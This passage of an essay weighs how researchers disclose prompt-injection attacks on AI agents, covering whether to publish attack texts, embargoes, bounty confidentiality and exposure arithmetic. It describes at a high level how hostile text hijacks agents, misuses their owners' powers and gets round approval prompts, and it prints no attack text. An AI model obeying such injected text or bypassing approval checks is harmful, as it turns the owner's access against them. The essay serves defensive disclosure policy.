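It is harder to say whether a library of specific prompts still helps attackers. Chen and colleagues found that published injections seldom worked as written, but often worked after an automated attacker revised them. Cox could attribute that success to the published text, while Miessler could attribute it to the automation. Running the same automated attacker with and without a library of published prompts would show how many attempts the library saves.

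In the earlier *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, Michael Bargury of Zenity agrees with Cox's premise but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He argues that if a vendor blocks one prompt, another will turn up, often on the same day, so calling the flaw "fixed" misleads customers. An attacker who hijacks an agent can do anything the agent can do for its owner, and the vendor determines how much that is when it chooses between power and safety. Bargury thinks users deserve to see the results of that choice, and that vendors won't hold back powerful features without public scrutiny.

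Bargury suggests treating prompt injections like malware. Nobody reports each new malicious program privately to Microsoft or Apple, because any general-purpose computer can run one. Instead, he says, security companies openly share the program's hash, a short fingerprint that identifies the file.

A hash lets defenders recognise a malicious file without anyone having to share the file. A hash of a malicious prompt would be almost useless, because changing one word of the prompt changes the hash. To recognise reworded versions, defenders need either the prompt itself or a good description of how it works, and an attacker could use either.

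Bargury's more useful proposal is to disclose problems in the agent's architecture rather than a particular prompt. For example, a researcher might reveal that an assistant reads email from strangers and can send files without asking its owner. The vendor can change that design, and a customer can understand the problem without seeing any attack text. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) similarly criticise testers for focusing on flaws in individual models and overlooking the larger systems around them.

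### Who gains from the knowledge

Miessler's comparison with Metasploit and the comparison with zero-day exploits that he attributes to Cox both come from ordinary software. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, had warned AI researchers against borrowing such comparisons too freely. They wrote after OpenAI delayed the full release of its language model GPT-2 in 2019 for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake text. Critics of the delay argued, as security researchers often do, that openness helps defenders more than attackers.

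Shevlane and Dafoe argue that the balance of benefits and harms depends on the field. An attacker gains little from a publication if they would have discovered the same thing anyway, or if they can't use it. Attackers in a "Goldilocks zone" gain the most because they are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Ready-made exploit code extends this zone to beginners.

Miessler's argument therefore has a gap. Capable attackers may well know everything that researchers publish, but less capable attackers matter too, and there are more of them. The person who attacked Cline may have been in the Goldilocks zone, because they were already looking for projects with weak automation but apparently needed Adnan Khan's test copy to attack this one. But the zone will shrink if Miessler is right that almost anyone will soon be able to ask a model to build an attack program.

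Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. Researchers should ask what policy they would want the whole field to follow, since otherwise each can use the others to justify publishing.

Publishing an exploit helps defenders more when a fix exists and is easy to distribute. Software usually meets both conditions, because a vendor can often write a complete patch within weeks and send it out over the internet. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a weakness in master-key locks that a computer security researcher published in 2003. It let someone with an ordinary key to one door work out the key to every door in the building. The only complete fix was to replace the locks with ones that had no master key, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible.

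They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. But they were thinking mainly of people who misuse AI to deceive others, such as criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice by phone, and a software patch can't stop people from trusting a familiar voice.

An AI agent's vendor can repair ordinary mistakes in the software around the model, as with the photo viewer, but the model's tendency to obey a stranger's text is harder to fix, like the flaw in the master-key lock. Many attacks on agents need both kinds of weakness, and publishing them can at least lead the vendor to repair the software.

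Shevlane and Dafoe note that a large technology company may be the defender most likely to discover an attack independently. That now seems true of the biggest makers of agents, which run automated attackers against their own models. Their customers have nothing comparable, so they may learn much more from a public demonstration than the vendor does. A customer deciding whether to connect an agent to company email needs to know what the attack did, but not how the attacker worded it.

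### How much faster a repair has to be

A simple formula compares the benefit of a faster repair with the harm from extra attacks:

expected attacks ≈ exposed systems × attack rate × time exposed

The attack rate here is the share of exposed systems that attackers hit in a week. The table uses invented numbers.

| Invented case | Exposed systems | Attacked per week | Weeks exposed | Expected attacks |
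|---|---|---|---|---|
| The flaw stays private | 1,000 | 0.1% | 50 | 50 |
| Publication brings a repair in 3 weeks | 1,000 | 1% | 3 | 30 |
| Publication brings a repair in 10 weeks | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 100 |

In this example, publication makes attacks ten times as frequent but speeds up the repair, which would otherwise take 50 weeks. A repair in three weeks shortens exposure almost 17-fold, so the total number of attacks falls. The total is unchanged if the repair takes five weeks and doubles if it takes ten. If the number of exposed systems stays the same, publication reduces attacks only when it shortens exposure by a larger factor than it raises the attack rate.

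Publishing is easier to justify if many attackers already know about the flaw. Suppose they would hit 0.5% of the systems each week without publication and 1% with it. Publication then only doubles the rate, so any repair within 25 weeks reduces the total number of systems hit. If Miessler is right that attackers already know, publishing would be justified even when the vendor is fairly slow.

These numbers are hard to measure. Arora and colleagues found that disclosure made vendors about two and a half times as likely to release a patch on a given day. If that is right and users get the patch at once, average exposure falls by about the same factor, so publication would reduce attacks only if it raised the attack rate by a smaller factor. Cyentia's 15-fold difference in exploitation isn't an estimate of that increase, because it doesn't isolate the effect of publishing code. Individual cases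 also vary widely, and few vendors respond to publication as fast as Cline did.

Exposure also ends gradually when users have to install a patch. Lohn and Jackson (2022) modelled this in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* for flaws that became public before a patch existed. They multiplied the share of systems still unpatched by the chance that somebody had built an exploit. Using data from earlier studies, they estimated that the exploitable share would peak at 41% after 55 days and still be 8.5% after a year.

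In Lohn and Jackson's model, eliminating the time vendors took to write patches made little difference. Getting patches installed five times faster helped much more. Lohn and Jackson may have exaggerated this contrast, because they assumed it would take about 100 days for half of all systems to get a patch, while Nappa and colleagues had measured a median of 45. Even at 45 days, installing a patch would take longer than writing it for most flaws.

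A demonstration that makes the vendor fix the flaw faster can greatly shorten exposure when the agent runs on the vendor's own servers, but less when users have to update the agent themselves.

The formula gives every attack the same weight, whether the hijacked agent writes a silly summary or leaks a company's passwords. It also covers only the product in the demonstration. If the same attack works on other vendors' agents, publication puts their users at risk too, and the first vendor's fix doesn't protect them.

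### When no complete repair exists

If the vendor can't remove a weakness, publication may not shorten the exposure. In the invented example, 1,000 systems would remain exposed for all 50 weeks at the higher attack rate, and attackers would hit 500 of them instead of 50. Publication would keep that number at 50 only if 900 of the 1,000 owners switched the agent off or restricted it enough to make the attack harmless.

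Suppose the researcher publishes the result without the attack text, and the attack rate rises only from 0.1% to 0.12% a week. Publication would then prevent as many attacks as it caused if just 167 owners restricted their agents. These numbers are also invented, but withholding the text matters most when no repair is available to offset the extra attacks.

Owners can restrict an agent without giving it up completely. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, by David C, describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary one, but those fixes don't work for language models. The cybersecurity news site The Record reports that David C pointed to one possible solution, whose own author admitted it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI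 agents".

Rehberger's "AI Kill Chain", which Willison describes, has three steps: hostile text hijacks the model, the model misuses its owner's powers, and a tool acts automatically. A vendor or owner who can't prevent the first step may still be able to block the last one, for example by requiring approval before the agent sends anything. But Willison notes that some of Rehberger's attacks got around approval requests, and many people approve dangerous requests anyway.

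It is unclear how many owners would restrict an agent after a demonstration. The record on patching isn't encouraging, since organisations have taken weeks to install patches even after official warnings of attacks. Restricting an agent also removes a feature its owner wanted, which a patch usually doesn't. Company administrators are probably the best hope, because one administrator can protect thousands of employees by changing a central setting.

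For these readers, a useful demonstration would name the product and version, describe what the hijacked agent could read and do, and report how many attempts succeeded and how many failed. Most importantly, it would identify a setting that stops the attack. A researcher can publish all of this without revealing the attack prompt.

If no such setting exists, customers can only stop using the feature or press the vendor to redesign it. Bargury expects public scrutiny to help with the redesign. It may, but Zenity's own 2024 demonstration against Microsoft Copilot had little visible effect.

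### What to publish, when and to whom

Researchers who publish agent attacks in 2026 often withhold some details. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), one of the more cautious papers, studies injections that wait for a trigger before taking effect. It reports only overall success rates and includes no working attack on a named product. Its researchers are withholding the dataset and product-specific details from the public until every affected vendor has had time to respond.

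Reporting only an overall rate for a group of products gives attackers very little, but customers can't tell how their own product did, and outsiders can't check whether the tests were fair. It also puts little pressure on any one vendor, because the rate covers its competitors too. Publishing a result for each named product would restore much of that pressure without revealing any attack text, though attackers would also learn which product to try first.

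*FORGE* (2026) gives more detail about attacks that feed misinformation to research agents, which search for sources and write reports. It outlines the method and describes a defence, but leaves out the most effective attack material and the tools for producing it. Other researchers can therefore study the weakness, though they have to rebuild part of the attack to test a new defence properly. All the tests were offline and did not touch any commercial product. This protected the public, but customers still don't know whether the products they use would fail in the same way.

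Another option is to publish the details later. *Voluntary Servitude* (2026), a paper on attacks that abuse safety warnings, reports notifying the makers of every model, browser agent and detector it tested. Each notice included a defence and began a 90-day embargo, which is extended if a fix is under way. The full defence is already public, but the complete attack material will be released only after the embargo, to researchers who request it. Defenders can therefore start work immediately, though attackers can sometimes learn from a defence how to get around it, a general risk that Shevlane and Dafoe point out.

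Delaying publication protects users only if defenses improve in the meantime. *GitInject* (2026) describes attacks on AI agents that help build and test software. Its researchers gave GitHub, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google full details and waited out the agreed disclosure period before releasing the attack scenarios and their testing framework. This gave the companies a fair chance to respond, but a flaw can remain after the disclosure period ends. Researchers should repeat the attack on the last day of that period. If it still works and the vendor has no fix planned, they can publish the result and a way to restrict the agent, but withhold the attack text.

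Sharing attack texts privately lets defenders use them without making them public. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a public competition that produced 8,648 successful attacks on 13 models. They published the overall results and the testing software but held back most of the attack texts. Each participating AI company received the attacks on its own models and on openly downloadable ones, and the UK and US governments' AI testing institutes received all the attacks.

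The organisers publicly released only 95 attacks, all of which had worked against Qwen, an openly downloadable Chinese model, but not against any closed model. Withholding the rest made sense for users of the closed models, since some attack strategies had worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of model. People who run Qwen themselves got less protection. Outside researchers can ask to have a model tested on the full benchmark without seeing every attack, but they have to rely on the organisers to run the test.

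Private reports can also lead to very fast fixes. The law firm Burges Salmon describes two flaws that CAISI, the US government's AI testing institute, found in ChatGPT Agent. An attacker could take control of a user's session and impersonate them about half the time. OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day. The attack combined hijacking of the model with ordinary software flaws, which probably made it easier to stop. CAISI is also harder to ignore than an unknown researcher, and many of the vendors that Piao and colleagues examined had no channel for reporting flaws.

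The public loses most when a private report must stay private forever. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe bounty programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic for jailbreaks that help people make weapons of mass destruction. Participants must sign confidentiality agreements, and Anthropic's agreement covers even flaws the company has already resolved. A researcher whose jailbreak works on several companies' models may not be free to warn the other companies. The same terms would be just as harmful for agent hijacking, where one attack can also affect several vendors.

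According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, two British government bodies thought bounty programmes could help make AI safeguards more secure. They could do so without requiring permanent silence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the full prompts and harmful outputs kept confidential, but would let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable period. Anthropic already runs a more open programme for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It pays nothing, but researchers don't have to sign a confidentiality agreement, can publish once they have agreed the timing, and can tell other affected vendors.

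FLARE-AI, the reporting system that Longpre and colleagues built, makes it easier to report a flaw to several vendors at once. A researcher fills in one form with only six required fields. The system suggests recipients, and the researcher chooses among AI developers, security agencies and flaw databases.

Sending a report to more organisations protects more products but also creates more chances for a leak, as happened with the PHP flaws in October 2026. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central store of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers, so FLARE-AI keeps no copies by default. FLARE-AI can't make a vendor act on a report, and nobody has measured whether it speeds up repairs. It also doesn't warn users, so the researcher still has to decide what to tell the public.

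Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would notify all affected companies under a limited embargo, help researchers publish afterwards, and report how long each model's flaws took to fix. Researchers could use those repair times to help estimate how long each model's users stay exposed, which they now mostly have to guess.
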